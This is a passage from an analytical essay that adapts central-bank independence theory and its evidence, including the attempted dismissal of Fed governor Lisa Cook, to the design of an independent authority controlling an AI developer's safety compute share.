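If crunch time lasted 18 months, as in Gan's baseline, a developer that reviewed its compute budget every quarter would make about six decisions, which would give it some reason to protect its reputation. But it would no longer have that reason at the last review, and people who realised this would trust the earlier decisions less.

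They would also learn too late. Gan finds that safety compute is generally most valuable early in the period, because what researchers learn then reduces the danger at every later stage. By the time two bad reviews had exposed a developer, the best time to use that compute would have passed.

Rogoff suggested that a government might strengthen a promise by linking it to many others, so that breaking one would damage its reputation for keeping all of them. This could help an AI developer if business continues more or less normally after crunch time, since the developer would still need customers, investors and governments to believe its promises.

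People are also less likely to guess correctly about something that happens once. Wage setters can draw on many years of inflation, but nobody has been through a crunch time. If researchers and politicians naively expect a safety share of 30% and the developer then chooses θ, its payoff is 0.030, which is more than it could get from full commitment. A developer that expects to fool people therefore has no selfish reason to delegate.

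Too much cynicism also hurts the developer. Suppose the developer appoints the authority with ω = 1, but people still expect a share of only 20%. The developer then devotes more compute to safety research without earning any extra trust, and its payoff is 0.0175, less than if it had kept control.

### No monthly figure for safety

Governments publish inflation figures every month, so the public can soon see whether a central banker is as tough on inflation as promised. The share of compute that goes to safety is harder to measure, though not impossible. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as saying that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But Gan notes that Anthropic's 6% figure for safety came from best-effort labels covering a single week.

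Even a perfect measurement of the safety share would show only how much went into safety research, not how much safer AI systems became, which is what matters. Gan's model measures safety knowledge by how much it proportionally reduces the risk of catastrophe, and nobody knows how to observe that reduction.

The speed of AI research is already hard to assess. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview staff. Much of the confidential evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Progress on safety is probably harder to assess, because a model that can do a new task will do it when asked, but a dangerous tendency may appear rarely or only after the model is in use.

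The closest equivalent to an inflation target would be a limit on the risk itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed capping the existential risk each company may create per month, for example at 1%, as estimated by outside assessors. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that a regulator can guarantee both a cap like this and a deadline for development only if it knows that safety research will be at least somewhat productive. If the research is weak, staying under the cap could delay development by years.

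An authority that controls only the safety share doesn't have to estimate the risk, but its success is then hard to judge. Shoppers notice within months when a central banker fails. This authority could devote 30% of compute to safety research every quarter without achieving anything, and outsiders might not find out until something went badly wrong.

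## Contracts, targets and override clauses

Rogoff's banker lowers average inflation but responds too little to shocks. In the worked example, the best such banker reduced society's expected loss to 0.87, while an ideal rule would have reduced it to 0.75. During the 1990s, several economists tried to close that gap. They still left the decision to a central banker, but they worked on the terms of the job as well as who should hold it.

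### Paying for results

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, proposed tying the banker's rewards to inflation. Suppose that the banker has the same preferences as society but loses t for every point of inflation. The banker then makes the following as small as possible:

½π² + ½λ(y − k)² + tπ

Raising inflation by a tiny amount d now costs (π + t)d instead of πd. The benefit is still λa(k − y)d, so the banker stops at

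π = λa(k − y) − t

If t equals λak, average inflation is zero. The penalty lowers inflation by the same amount whatever the shock, so the banker still responds to shocks as society would like. In the worked example, where t is 1, the oil shock of −2 raises inflation from 0 to 1 and lowers output to one point below normal. Society's loss that year is 2.5, compared with 4 without the contract. Its expected loss over many years is 0.75, the same as under the ideal rule.

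The contract also includes a fixed payment, which the government can set at whatever level persuades somebody to take the job (Persson and Tabellini, *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited*, 2024).

For compute, suppose that the developer's head of research sets the safety share, has the same preferences as the developer at crunch time, and earns a reward of g per unit of the safety share. Raising s by d costs c(s − θ)d and earns gd, so the best choice is

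s = θ + g/c

With c = 1 and g = 0.1, this is 20% or 40%, depending on θ. The average is 30% and the developer's payoff is 0.025, excluding the reward itself, which a lower salary could offset. This matches the full-commitment result with no loss of flexibility, and nobody outside the company has to know θ.

The bonus does not have to be enormous. If the head of research bears only 1% of the developer's losses, a bonus of 1% of g is enough. An executive whose wealth is mostly company stock would need a much bigger bonus than a salaried manager.

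The rate is difficult to set correctly because nobody has measured how much trust is worth to a developer. At half the correct rate, the head of research adds five points to θ instead of ten, and the payoff is 0.0238, which achieves three quarters of the possible gain. At twice the correct rate, the payoff falls to 0.020 and the developer gains nothing.

The contract also calls for a different kind of appointee, someone who shares the developer's priorities rather than a safety advocate. In *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* (1995), Walsh notes that a simple inflation contract works only if the banker weighs output and inflation as society does. If the developer offers the same reward to an authority that already aims for 30% with a weight of ω = 1, the authority will choose 25% or 35%, for a payoff of 0.0238. But appointing someone who shares the developer's priorities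 is risky, because if the bonus fails for any reason, that person will do exactly what the developer would have done.

### Aiming past the mark

Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, found a way to get the same result without paying anyone. The government sets the bank's target below the inflation rate it actually wants, by the size of the bias. If the best inflation rate is 2% and the bias is one point, the government tells the bank to aim for 1%, and inflation averages 2%.

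To see why this works, let the best rate be zero and the bias be b, so that the target is −b. The bank's loss from inflation is then

½(π + b)² = ½π² + bπ + ½b²

The middle term is Walsh's penalty. The last term is a constant, so it doesn't affect any decision. Svensson concluded that a bank with this target does better than Rogoff's banker, and that a target looks much easier to implement than a contract. He also accepted that inflation may exceed the target on average and that the target may not be fully credible.

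The exact counterpart for compute is to tell the authority to aim for θ plus ten points. But outsiders can't see θ, so they couldn't tell whether the authority was obeying. A fixed, published target can do almost as well if it is very high and the authority gives it only partial weight. An authority that put a weight of one quarter on a 70% target would choose 22% or 38%, for a payoff of 0.0248.

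An authority that announces a 70% target and delivers 30% will look incompetent or dishonest, and the gap would be hard to explain to a Senate committee. That would undermine the purpose of the arrangement, which was to make the developer's promises believable. People can get used to a central bank that misses its target by a point every year, but they would not have time to get used to this authority's misses.

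### When the temptation varies

A fixed penalty or target works less well if the bias changes from year to year. Herrendorf and Lockwood (1997), in *Rogoff's "Conservative" Central Banker Restored*, considered what happens when wage setters learn about a shock before they sign their contracts. If they know in January that a drought will ruin the harvest, they expect the central bank to try to offset the damage, and they set wages that already allow for the resulting inflation. The bias is therefore larger after bad news than after good news.

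Suppose this news makes the bias 0 in half of years and 2 in the others. A fixed penalty of 1 brings average inflation to zero, but inflation is still −1 in half of years and 1 in the others, which adds 0.5 to society's expected loss. The government would like to vary the penalty with the news, but it may be impossible to specify in advance which news should count.

A banker with a weight of 0.5 on output is only half as tempted to inflate. With a penalty of 0.5, this banker's inflation varies between −0.5 and 0.5, which adds only 0.125 to the loss. The loss from unforeseen shocks rises from 0.250 to 0.278, a small enough increase that a conservative banker is again worth having, but in addition to a contract rather than in place of one.

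Persson and Tabellini reach a similar conclusion. If the bias varies and the contract can't adjust for this, their best contract adds a penalty on the square of the distance from a target. This makes the banker care more about inflation, much as Rogoff suggested. The penalty should be harsher if the bias varies a lot and milder if the bank has large shocks to offset.

An AI developer's temptation could vary too. Suppose that, shortly before crunch time, everyone can see whether there will be a race. In a race, the developer will prefer a safety share of 10%, and trust is worth more (g = 0.15) because politicians are worried. Without a race, the developer will prefer 30% and g is only 0.05. The ideal shares are then 25% with a race and 35% without one. If both cases are equally likely, a fixed reward of 0.1 leads to shares of 20% and 40%, and the average payoff is 0.0200. An authority that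 aims for 40% with ω = 1 chooses exactly 25% and 35%, which raises the average payoff to 0.0213. A safety-weighted authority is therefore most useful if the developer will want to cut safety research when other people most want it to continue.

### A right to overrule, at a price

The economist Susanne Lohmann proposed in 1992 that the government keep the power to override the central bank, but at a cost, κ (kappa), for emergencies in which a conservative banker would be too stubborn.

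Suppose wage setters expect zero inflation, and overriding the banker who ignores output adds 1 to the government's loss. In a year with no shock, an override would reduce society's loss only from 0.5 to 0.25, so the government wouldn't override. If the oil shock of −2 hits and the banker holds inflation at zero, society's loss is 4.5. The government would then override the banker and choose inflation of 1.5, because this reduces society's loss by more than 1, to 2.25.

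The banker expects this and would rather allow some inflation than lose control. Inflation of 0.5 is just enough to prevent an override, because it lowers the loss to 3.25. Overriding would then gain the government exactly 1, so it has no reason to act. The banker is strict in ordinary years but gives way in terrible ones, and the government never uses the override. Lohmann showed that a government able to choose both the banker's preferences and the cost of an override does better than one that simply appoints an independent banker, whether conservative or not.

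Now suppose that an AI developer can override its safety authority. An override at crunch time would move the share to θ and save the developer ½c(s − θ)². It does this whenever

½c(s − θ)² > κ

With c = 1 and κ = 0.005, the developer will tolerate a share up to ten percentage points from the one it prefers. An authority that wants 30% will therefore set the share at 20% when θ is 10% and at 30% when θ is 30%, for an average of 25%. Without the override clause, this authority would always impose 30%, and the payoff would be 0.020. The clause raises the payoff to 0.0225, even though the developer never has to use it.

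An authority that wanted to spend everything on safety research would do even better. It would go as far as the developer allowed, which is 20% or 40%, and the payoff would be 0.025. The cost of the override would then matter more than the authority's preferences.

But the fanatic always sets the highest share the developer will tolerate. If it overestimates θ by a single point, the developer will override it and the extra safety research will disappear. The developer also has a reason to lie. If it prefers 30%, it can claim to prefer 20% and get a share of 30% instead of 40%.

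In *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared (2016) studied a general version of this problem, in which an agent knows more than the person in charge and is biased towards going too far. They found that if an audit is cheap enough, the best arrangement is a limit with an escape clause. For example, a developer might be free to reduce the safety share to 20%, but need an auditor to confirm its reasons before going lower.

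An override could require a payment or a difficult vote, or cause public embarrassment. New Zealand's 1989 central bank law let the government override the agreed inflation target in extreme circumstances, according to *Legislating for independence*, an entry in Te Ara, the country's official online encyclopedia. Walsh argues that such instructions do a government more political damage when it must give them publicly. Anthropic's shareholders have a comparable power over the trust that elects directors to its board.

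A cost that seems high today may be trivial later, when the stakes are much higher. If c grew tenfold, the same κ would protect a gap of only about three percentage points. Defining the cost as a fraction of the company's value would be safer than setting it as a sum of money.

### Changing the target with notice

Central banks do revise their targets. Clayton and Schaab (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Inflation Targets*, argue that a central bank can safely change its own target, as long as it does so one period in advance. In their scheme, the bank's penalty is

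b(π − τ)

Here τ (tau) is the target and b is the penalty for each point of inflation above it. The bank chooses both a period ahead, so it can't raise this year's target to excuse this year's inflation. When it sets next year's target, it still has a reason to care what inflation people will expect.

The bank may also know more about the economy than the public. It would like businesses to expect low inflation, because that would let it increase output today. But forecasting low inflation lowers its target for next year, so it can expect a bigger penalty. Clayton and Schaab show that these two incentives exactly offset each other.

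The same method works for compute. Suppose the authority announces a share τ and then receives g(s − τ), which is a bonus if the actual share s is above τ and a fine if it is below. Announcing one point more gains the developer 0.001 in extra trust but costs the authority 0.001, so even an authority that cares about the developer's payoff gains nothing by exaggerating.

Clayton and Schaab's work on monetary policy gives one estimate of how long the notice should be. They find that almost all of the promises that matter fall within five years, which supports reviewing the target every five years, as Canada does. Five years is more than three times as long as the 18-month crunch time in Gan's baseline.

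Suppose θ has a one-in-four chance each quarter of switching between 10% and 30%, and the authority adds ten percentage points to its best forecast of θ. If it needs no notice, the payoff is 0.025. With one quarter's notice, it chooses 25% or 35% and the payoff is 0.0213. With three quarters' notice, the payoff is 0.0201, hardly better than a fixed pledge of 30%.

Three months' notice might be enough for a researcher thinking of leaving, but not for a legislature that needs a year to pass a law. One compromise would let the authority raise the safety share immediately, for example after an alarming test result, but require notice before lowering it, since the people who relied on the promise are hurt mainly by cuts.

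### Who measures, and who pays

The designs differ in what outsiders need to know and in who has to enforce them.

| Design | What someone must measure | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per unit of safety share | The safety share | Whoever pays the bonus |
| Shifted target | The safety share, and θ if the target moves with it | Whoever appoints the authority |
| Override clause | Whether the developer has overridden the authority | Whoever collects the cost |
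| Target with notice | The safety share, and what the authority announced and when | Whoever pays the bonus or collects the fine |

An override clause needs the least measurement, provided the developer can't get what it wants by quietly ignoring the authority. The other designs all depend on the safety share being reported honestly.

New Zealand had trouble even with an inflation target. Its central bank agreed with the government to keep consumer price inflation between 0 and 2%, and the governor could lose the job for missing the target. *Accountability in Practice* (Walsh 1996) describes how inflation rose above the range in late 1994 and the bank began to emphasise "underlying" inflation. The bank had a good reason, because the consumer price index included interest costs, so raising interest rates to fight inflation increased measured inflation. But the government was then judging the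 bank by a statistic that the bank itself calculated.

Underlying inflation then reached 2.1% in the year to March 1996. The finance minister demanded an explanation, and the governor and the chairman of the bank's directors replied in public letters. The directors said the breach should not put the governor's job in question. Walsh thinks the bank kept its credibility, mainly because it had already brought ordinary inflation down.

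An AI developer would have no such record. And if the bonus depends on the safety share, relabelling ten percentage points of existing work as safety earns the same bonus as moving ten points of compute to safety. Someone who doesn't receive the bonus should define what counts as safety work and measure the share.

Judging the authority by how safe the AI systems turn out to be would probably take too long. Svensson (1996), in *Inflation Forecast Targeting*, points out that monetary policy takes about one and a half to two years to affect inflation, and recommends judging a central bank by its inflation forecast. With a similar delay, crunch time could be over before anyone saw the results of the authority's first decision. So outsiders would have to judge the authority by its plan for the next quarter, preferably with forecasts from people who don't work for the developer.

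Persson and Tabellini think central bankers probably care much more about their reputations than about pay. Sweden's parliament has commissioned four outside reviews of its central bank's policy, and Norway has had one every year for more than two decades. Public criticism from respected experts could also matter to the head of a safety authority, but a yearly review would be too slow.

Any bonus would be unreliable if the developer, the obvious payer, paid it directly. At crunch time, cutting the share from θ plus ten points back to θ would save the developer 0.005, and it could offer the authority part of that saving to cancel the contract. If an outsider paid the bonus, the same cut would forfeit 0.010 of it, so the developer and the authority would lose by colluding. The developer could still fund the bonus by giving the money to a trustee in advance.

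If outsiders gain 0.1 per unit of the safety share, as in the earlier example, a government could also add that amount to the reward. The share would then be 30% or 50%, and the combined payoff to the developer and outsiders would be 0.060, compared with 0.050 under an authority that always imposes 30%.

Walsh asks why a government that can commit itself to a contract with its central banker, as he proposes, can't simply commit itself to low inflation. He answers that institutions are harder to change than policies, especially if a change requires a supermajority or a public announcement. But in *Is New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 an Optimal Central Bank Contract?* (1995), he also warns that a government able to renegotiate the target has an incentive to set it too high. New Zealand raised the top of its target range from 2% to 3% in 1996, the year of the breach.

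## Does delegation solve the problem or move it?

All these arrangements assume that the government will leave its central banker alone. But a government that wants a burst of inflation once wages are set also wants to remove a central banker who refuses to create it.

The economist Bennett McCallum argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) that contracts between governments and central banks "merely relocate" the motive for time inconsistency. Instead of promising low inflation, the government now promises not to interfere with the central bank. If it couldn't keep the first promise, it is not obvious why it would keep the second.

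McCallum also denied that a central bank with discretion has to produce too much inflation. The bank could notice that surprise inflation gains nothing on average and stop attempting it, while still responding to recessions. That is possible, but in the worked example, a bank that looks only at the current year does better by allowing some inflation whenever people expect none, so it would need another reason to hold back.

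McCallum still favours independent central banks. In *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* (2010), he pointed out that easing monetary policy raises output and employment within two or three months but raises inflation a year or two later. An impatient official will therefore ease too often. AI research may have a similar lag, since a more capable model earns money soon and neglecting safety research may cause harm later. A patient official would choose better in both cases, but being patient doesn't help an official stay in the job.

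### What it costs to dismiss a banker

In the worked example without shocks, the banker could have a contract that holds inflation at zero. If wage setters expect zero inflation, the government can lower society's loss from 0.5 to 0.25 by dismissing the banker and choosing inflation of ½. If dismissal carries no penalty, the government will do this, wage setters will foresee it, and inflation will end up at 1, the same as without a banker.

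Now let dismissal cost the government κ, the symbol used earlier for the cost of Lohmann's override. If κ is above 0.25, dismissal isn't worthwhile and inflation stays at zero. If κ is lower, the government can still be trusted with a less ambitious banker, because it has less to gain by dismissing one. When wage setters expect inflation of π and the banker delivers it, dismissal gains the government ¼(1 − π)². Setting this equal to κ gives the lowest inflation that wage setters can believe in:

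π = 1 − 2√κ

| Cost of dismissing the banker (κ) | Lowest believable inflation | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.82 |
| 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |

So McCallum is right if dismissal costs nothing, but even a small cost reduces inflation. A cost of 0.01, which is 4% of what full protection requires, reduces it by 20%.

Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, also found that delegation achieves nothing if the government can freely change it after wages are set, and that "reappointment costs" lower inflation. But his result is more pessimistic, because some of the inflation bias always remains, however high these costs are. In his model they rise with the square of the change, so they are negligible for a small change, and the government always makes one.

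Suppose the government promises the banker a penalty of 1 for each point of inflation, enough to bring inflation to zero if the penalty stays in place. Changing the penalty by x causes the government a loss of ½χx². Once wages are set, the government will soften the penalty, and inflation will be 1/(1 + 2χ), which is 0.5 if χ is ½ and 0.2 if χ is 2. Starting with a harsher penalty would lower inflation further, but the government would then lose more by softening it.

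Both versions are realistic. Dismissing a governor is a single, conspicuous act that carries its own penalty. New Zealand's 1996 decision to raise the top of its inflation target range by one percentage point is the kind of small change Jensen had in mind. An AI developer could similarly leave its safety authority in office but cut the authority's budget a little each quarter.

Jensen also found that reappointment costs make the ideal policy harder to sustain through reputation. A government may keep inflation low because it fears that one lapse would bring back high inflation permanently. If reappointment costs make that outcome less bad, the government has less reason to keep inflation low.

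### Why a government might leave the banker alone

Rogoff considered a version of the objection in his 1986 paper, nine years before McCallum's. He answered that a central bank can be useful even if the legislature can revoke its charter, as long as revoking it takes time. In the United States, a major change in the law involves committee hearings, debate and long waits. If a surprise affects output only briefly, a government may need to bind itself for only a year or so at a time.

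A harsher critic would reply that the central bank is a "mere veil", because the government overrules it as soon as the two really disagree, and its apparent independence is just the government protecting its own reputation. Rogoff did not think he could dismiss this lightly. He noticed that delay requires somebody who wants it, so a legislature that unanimously agreed to overrule the bank would not stall. Creditors have a reason to use every procedural right they have, because unexpected inflation transfers wealth from them to debtors.

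Giordani and Spagnolo (2001) developed this answer into a direct reply to McCallum. They described how political institutions can slow the renegotiation of a central banker's terms, reduce what politicians gain from it or prevent it. Their example of credible delegation is the European Central Bank, whose statute is part of a treaty between member states. A finance minister who wants lower interest rates before an election can't get that treaty amended in time.

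Delegation also makes a broken commitment easier to see. The best monetary policy depends on shocks that the public sees poorly, so people can't easily tell a broken promise from a sensible response to bad news, but they can tell whether the central bank governor still has the job. If the best policy never changed, a government that could commit to keeping a governor could just as easily commit to the policy itself. Similarly, if an AI developer cut the share of its research devoted to safety, outsiders might accept that the research had stopped being useful, but they would find it harder to overlook the sudden departure of the person who disagreed.

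Halac and Yared (2020), in *Inflation Targeting under Political Pressure*, asked how much reputation can achieve without outside enforcement. In their model, the pressure on a central bank varies and outsiders can't observe it. The best arrangement is a cap on inflation. If the bank breaks the cap, people expect higher inflation, and the cap returns only after a spell of high enough inflation. Fear of that spell makes the bank respect the cap. If extreme pressure is rare enough, it is best to set a tight cap and accept that the bank will occasionally break it.

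For an AI developer, the rare period of extreme pressure would be crunch time. Because it may come only once, legal delay and visible costs matter more for compute than for money.

### Laws, dismissals and inflation

The best-known evidence for independent central banks comes from rich countries. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared 16 of these countries from 1955 to 1988. They measured independence by averaging two earlier indices, which were based largely on legal rules such as who appoints the governor and whether the bank has to lend to the government. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent banks and inflation of about 3% a year. Spain and New Zealand, near the bottom of the index, had inflation of about 8%. Growth and unemployment showed no clear relationship with independence.

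The comparison covers only sixteen countries, and a few at either end strongly influence the result. Germans also remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, which could explain both their central bank's independence and their low inflation. Repeating the comparison on recent data would be hard because so few rich countries still lack an independent central bank. Forder (2022), in *The fallacies of central bank independence*, calls the spread of independence an extraordinarily rapid global revolution, practically over by the time Britain passed its own law in 1998.

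Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti came closer to testing McCallum's objection in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992). They scored the central bank laws of 72 countries between 1950 and 1989 on 16 features, including the governor's term, the grounds for dismissal and the limits on lending to the government. They also counted how often each country changed its governor, which in Argentina was almost once a year on average. Stronger legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where frequent changes of governor went with higher inflation.

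This is roughly what we would expect from Jensen's argument, since the law made little difference where it was easy to dismiss the governor. But turnover is an imperfect measure. A governor who does whatever the president wants can stay for decades, and high inflation may be a cause of dismissals as well as a result.

Adam Posen disputed the result for rich countries too. In *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), he argued that banks and other financial firms dislike inflation and that their political support explains both independent central banks and low inflation. He built an index of how effectively a country's financial sector could oppose inflation, based partly on whether banks could also deal in securities and whether a federal system gave lobbyists several places to apply pressure. The index predicted inflation, and once he controlled for it, central bank independence did not improve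 the prediction.

His index involved a lot of judgement about which features matter. The two explanations are also compatible, because Rogoff needed people who would stall a hostile bill, and bankers who hate inflation would do that. If they keep politicians from repealing the law, it can still have an effect, but a country that copied the law without such bankers would benefit much less.

Posen also tested whether independence makes a central bank's promises believable. If it does, wage setters should adjust quickly when an independent bank sets out to reduce inflation, and the recession should be mild. In a 1998 study of 17 rich countries, he found that reducing inflation did no less harm to the economy where central banks were more independent. This is some evidence against Rogoff's model, in which the banker helps by changing what people expect.

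Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, Pablo Querubín and James Robinson (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, studied countries that gave their central banks more legal independence. They grouped the countries by how tightly other institutions, such as courts and legislatures, constrained the president or prime minister. Inflation fell most in the middle group. Countries with strong constraints already had fairly good policy and so had less to gain, while governments under weak constraints ignored the new law. Zimbabwe, for example, strengthened its central bank's independence in 1995 and had one of the worst hyperinflations in history thirteen years later.

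They also found what they called a seesaw effect, in which some governments that could no longer print money freely, including Argentina's, raised public spending to win political support instead. An AI developer that had lost control of its safety share might similarly do more capabilities research through a subsidiary or partner outside the authority's reach.

More recent studies have found that legal independence is associated with lower inflation. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) found this in 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013, especially in the more democratic ones. Luis Jácome and Samuel Pienknagura (2022) found the same association in a century of data from 17 Latin American countries. However, the history of those 17 countries also supports McCallum. Several of them, including Chile, Colombia and Peru, set up independent central banks in the 1920s, weakened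 them after the Depression began, and by the 1940s had made them lend to the government. Much of the region made its central banks independent in the 1990s, after very high inflation had made the idea popular.

Davide Romelli's 2024 index of central bank legislation in 155 countries shows that legal independence is still rising, and that the rise has picked up since 2016. But political pressure has not gone away. The economist Carola Binder searched country reports on 118 central banks and found signs of pressure at about 10% of them in an average year, nearly always in favour of easier money. According to Halac and Yared, she also found that pressure went with higher and more persistent inflation. The pressure isn't necessarily the cause, because governments may well push harder when the economy is already in trouble.

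A central bank's independence can change greatly in practice while the law stays the same, as it did in the United States. In a 2026 article for the Richmond Fed, Anna Kovner, the bank's research director, distinguishes independence in law from independence in practice. Congress gave the Federal Reserve its present structure in 1935, but during the Second World War and for some years afterwards, the Fed held interest rates down to make the government's debts cheaper. It regained control of rates only through an agreement with the Treasury in 1951.

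Presidents can also apply pressure privately. Richard Nixon pushed Federal Reserve officials for easier money before the 1972 election, and he didn't have to dismiss anyone to do it. Thomas Drechsel's *Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024) uses records of presidents' contacts with Fed officials from 1933 to 2016, particularly Nixon's. Drechsel estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, eventually raises prices by roughly 7 or 8%, with no lasting gain in output.

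### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

President Trump repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, and in August 2025 he tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of the seven governors on the Federal Reserve's board. No president had tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111 years. Governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the law allows a president to remove one only "for cause". Cook's term runs until 2038.

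Trump's stated cause was an accusation that Cook had claimed two homes at once as her main residence to get cheaper mortgages in 2021, before she joined the board. She denies it, and prosecutors have not charged her. A federal housing official published the accusation on 20 August. Trump called for her resignation within half an hour, and five days later he sent a letter saying she was dismissed. She sued, and a district court ordered that she stay in office while the case continued.

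In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on 29 June 2026, five of the nine Supreme Court justices upheld that order. The government had argued that courts could not review the president's reasons, that almost any concern about a governor's conduct would count as cause, and that judges could not keep a governor in office during a lawsuit. The majority rejected all three because accepting any of them would have turned protection from dismissal into "at-will employment".

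But the majority based its decision on procedure. Trump had not given Cook the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. The justices said that cause had to meet "a substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. They did not decide whether the mortgage accusation would meet it, and a footnote added that the president could try again.

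In October the White House set up a "committee of inquiry" to recommend whether there is cause to dismiss Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that its members are Trump's chief economic adviser, his choice for labour secretary and his appointee as head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Cook's lawyer called it a façade for a decision already made, and in November she declined to attend the hearing planned for December. The two sides had already asked the judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026).

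The law has not stopped repeated attempts to remove Cook, but it has kept her in office for more than 15 months. That fits Rogoff's view of delay better than the idea that the central bank is a mere veil. Her staying in office also depended on her willingness to fight, on lawyers, and on a fifth vote.

The majority worried that a governor could be pressured without being dismissed, because knowing that any past misstep could serve as a pretext would affect how she voted. Other officials have faced similar pressure. Rugaber (2026), in *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*, recounts how the Justice Department tried to investigate Jerome Powell, then the chair, over brief testimony about a building renovation. A judge threw out the subpoenas and the case later ended. It is hard to know whether such pressure has changed a vote, because an official who gave in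 would offer an economic reason for it.

On the same day as the Cook ruling, the justices decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. They held that Congress could not protect the agency's commissioners from dismissal. As DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains, the decision overturned a 1935 precedent and left the heads of most independent agencies without that protection.

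The commission's law was the more specific of the two, listing inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as the grounds for removal, while the Federal Reserve's law mentions only "cause". The majority treated the Federal Reserve differently because of its history, tracing its independence back to the country's first central banks, and was unwilling to "sow doubt" about such an important financial institution. A new federal agency for AI safety would have no such history. The majority also cautioned that Congress might not be able to give even the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers far removed from monetary policy.

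That history includes some failures. Congress let the charter of the First Bank of the United States expire in 1811, regretted it, and chartered a second bank in 1816. Andrew Jackson disliked having a national bank he couldn't control. In 1832 he vetoed a bill to extend its charter, telling voters that the bank made the rich richer, and he easily won re-election. The country then went without a central bank for about 80 years.

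### Who would defend a safety authority

The Federal Reserve has creditors, bankers, opposition politicians and judges who may come to its defence. A safety authority inside an AI company would have fewer defenders. When the pressure to move fast was greatest, most shareholders and employees with stock would gain from moving faster. The company's safety researchers might object, but by then they would have little leverage. Legal power is not much use when most of the company is opposed, as OpenAI's board found in 2023 when most of the staff sided with the chief executive it had dismissed.

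The people who would lose most from the authority's removal are mainly outside the company. In the compute example, an authority with ω = 1 sets a safety share of 20% when the developer would prefer 10%. Removing the authority would gain the developer 0.005, but if outsiders gain 0.1 per unit of the safety share, they would lose 0.010. The developer can ignore that loss unless outsiders have a right to block the removal. If they had that right, they would use it, because the developer's gain would be too small to compensate them.

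A charter or contract could give someone outside the company the right to block a removal. This only helps if that party isn't tempted as well. An investor will want a return, and a government that fears falling behind another country may want speed as much as the developer does. McCallum's objection then applies to that outside party too.

Delay in removing a safety authority would also have to last longer, because a central banker needs protection for about as long as wages stay fixed, while a safety authority needs it until crunch time is over. The 15 months that Cook has gained would cover most of the 18-month crunch time in Gan's baseline, but a company's directors could vote to remove the authority in an afternoon. The authority's founding documents could require a year's notice before anyone removed it. That would be a serious drawback if the authority proved incompetent, so there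 should be a faster way to replace its members without leaving the developer in control in the meantime.

The documents should also specify who decides whether there is cause to dismiss a member. If the developer's own executives decide, they can look for cause by investigating a member's expenses, just as the White House can by investigating a mortgage. An outside arbitrator would be safer, provided the member stayed in office until the ruling.

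Finally, opponents of a mandate with a fixed end date only have to wait for it to expire. The charter of the First Bank of the United States ran out in 1811, just before the government needed a bank during the War of 1812. Nobody knows when crunch time will begin, so an authority appointed for five years could lapse at an equally bad moment. Its mandate should continue until someone outside the company agrees to end it.

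## The powers and information such an authority would need

A safety authority that nobody can dismiss may still achieve nothing if the developer doesn't tell the authority how it is using its chips. To control the safety share, the authority has to learn that crunch time has begun, see where compute goes, choose the share, get its order carried out, and keep its staff and budget. People inside the developer do all of these jobs now, and they could obstruct the authority without openly refusing.

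| Task | Who does it in a developer now | What a refusal might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that crunch time has begun | Staff who write the company's risk reports | "Research is faster, but not fast enough to count" |
| Seeing where compute goes | Infrastructure and finance teams | Late figures, or totals with no description of the jobs |
| Setting the safety share | Senior executives, at a regular compute review | "We'll look at it next quarter" |
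| Carrying out the order | Engineers who run the software that assigns jobs to chips | Safety jobs wait while "urgent" ones go ahead |
| Keeping staff and budget | Executives | A reorganisation |

OpenAI publicly promised compute to its Superalignment team, but the leadership still turned down the team's requests for more GPU time. In August 2026 OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Those groups may do the work just as well, but the Preparedness team can no longer object if the work gets too small a budget.

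For now, the authority would take over decisions from people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) states that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up very little of what the company's AI agents wrote. If AI systems later decide which experiments to run, the authority's orders will have to bind them as well.

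### Goals and instruments

In 1994 the economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished between a central bank's goal independence, the freedom to choose what to aim for, such as the inflation rate, and its instrument independence, the freedom to choose how to reach a goal that somebody else has set, usually by changing interest rates. They thought a central bank should have only instrument independence, because in a democracy elected politicians should choose the goal. New Zealand's central bank worked roughly this way. Rogoff's conservative banker has both kinds.

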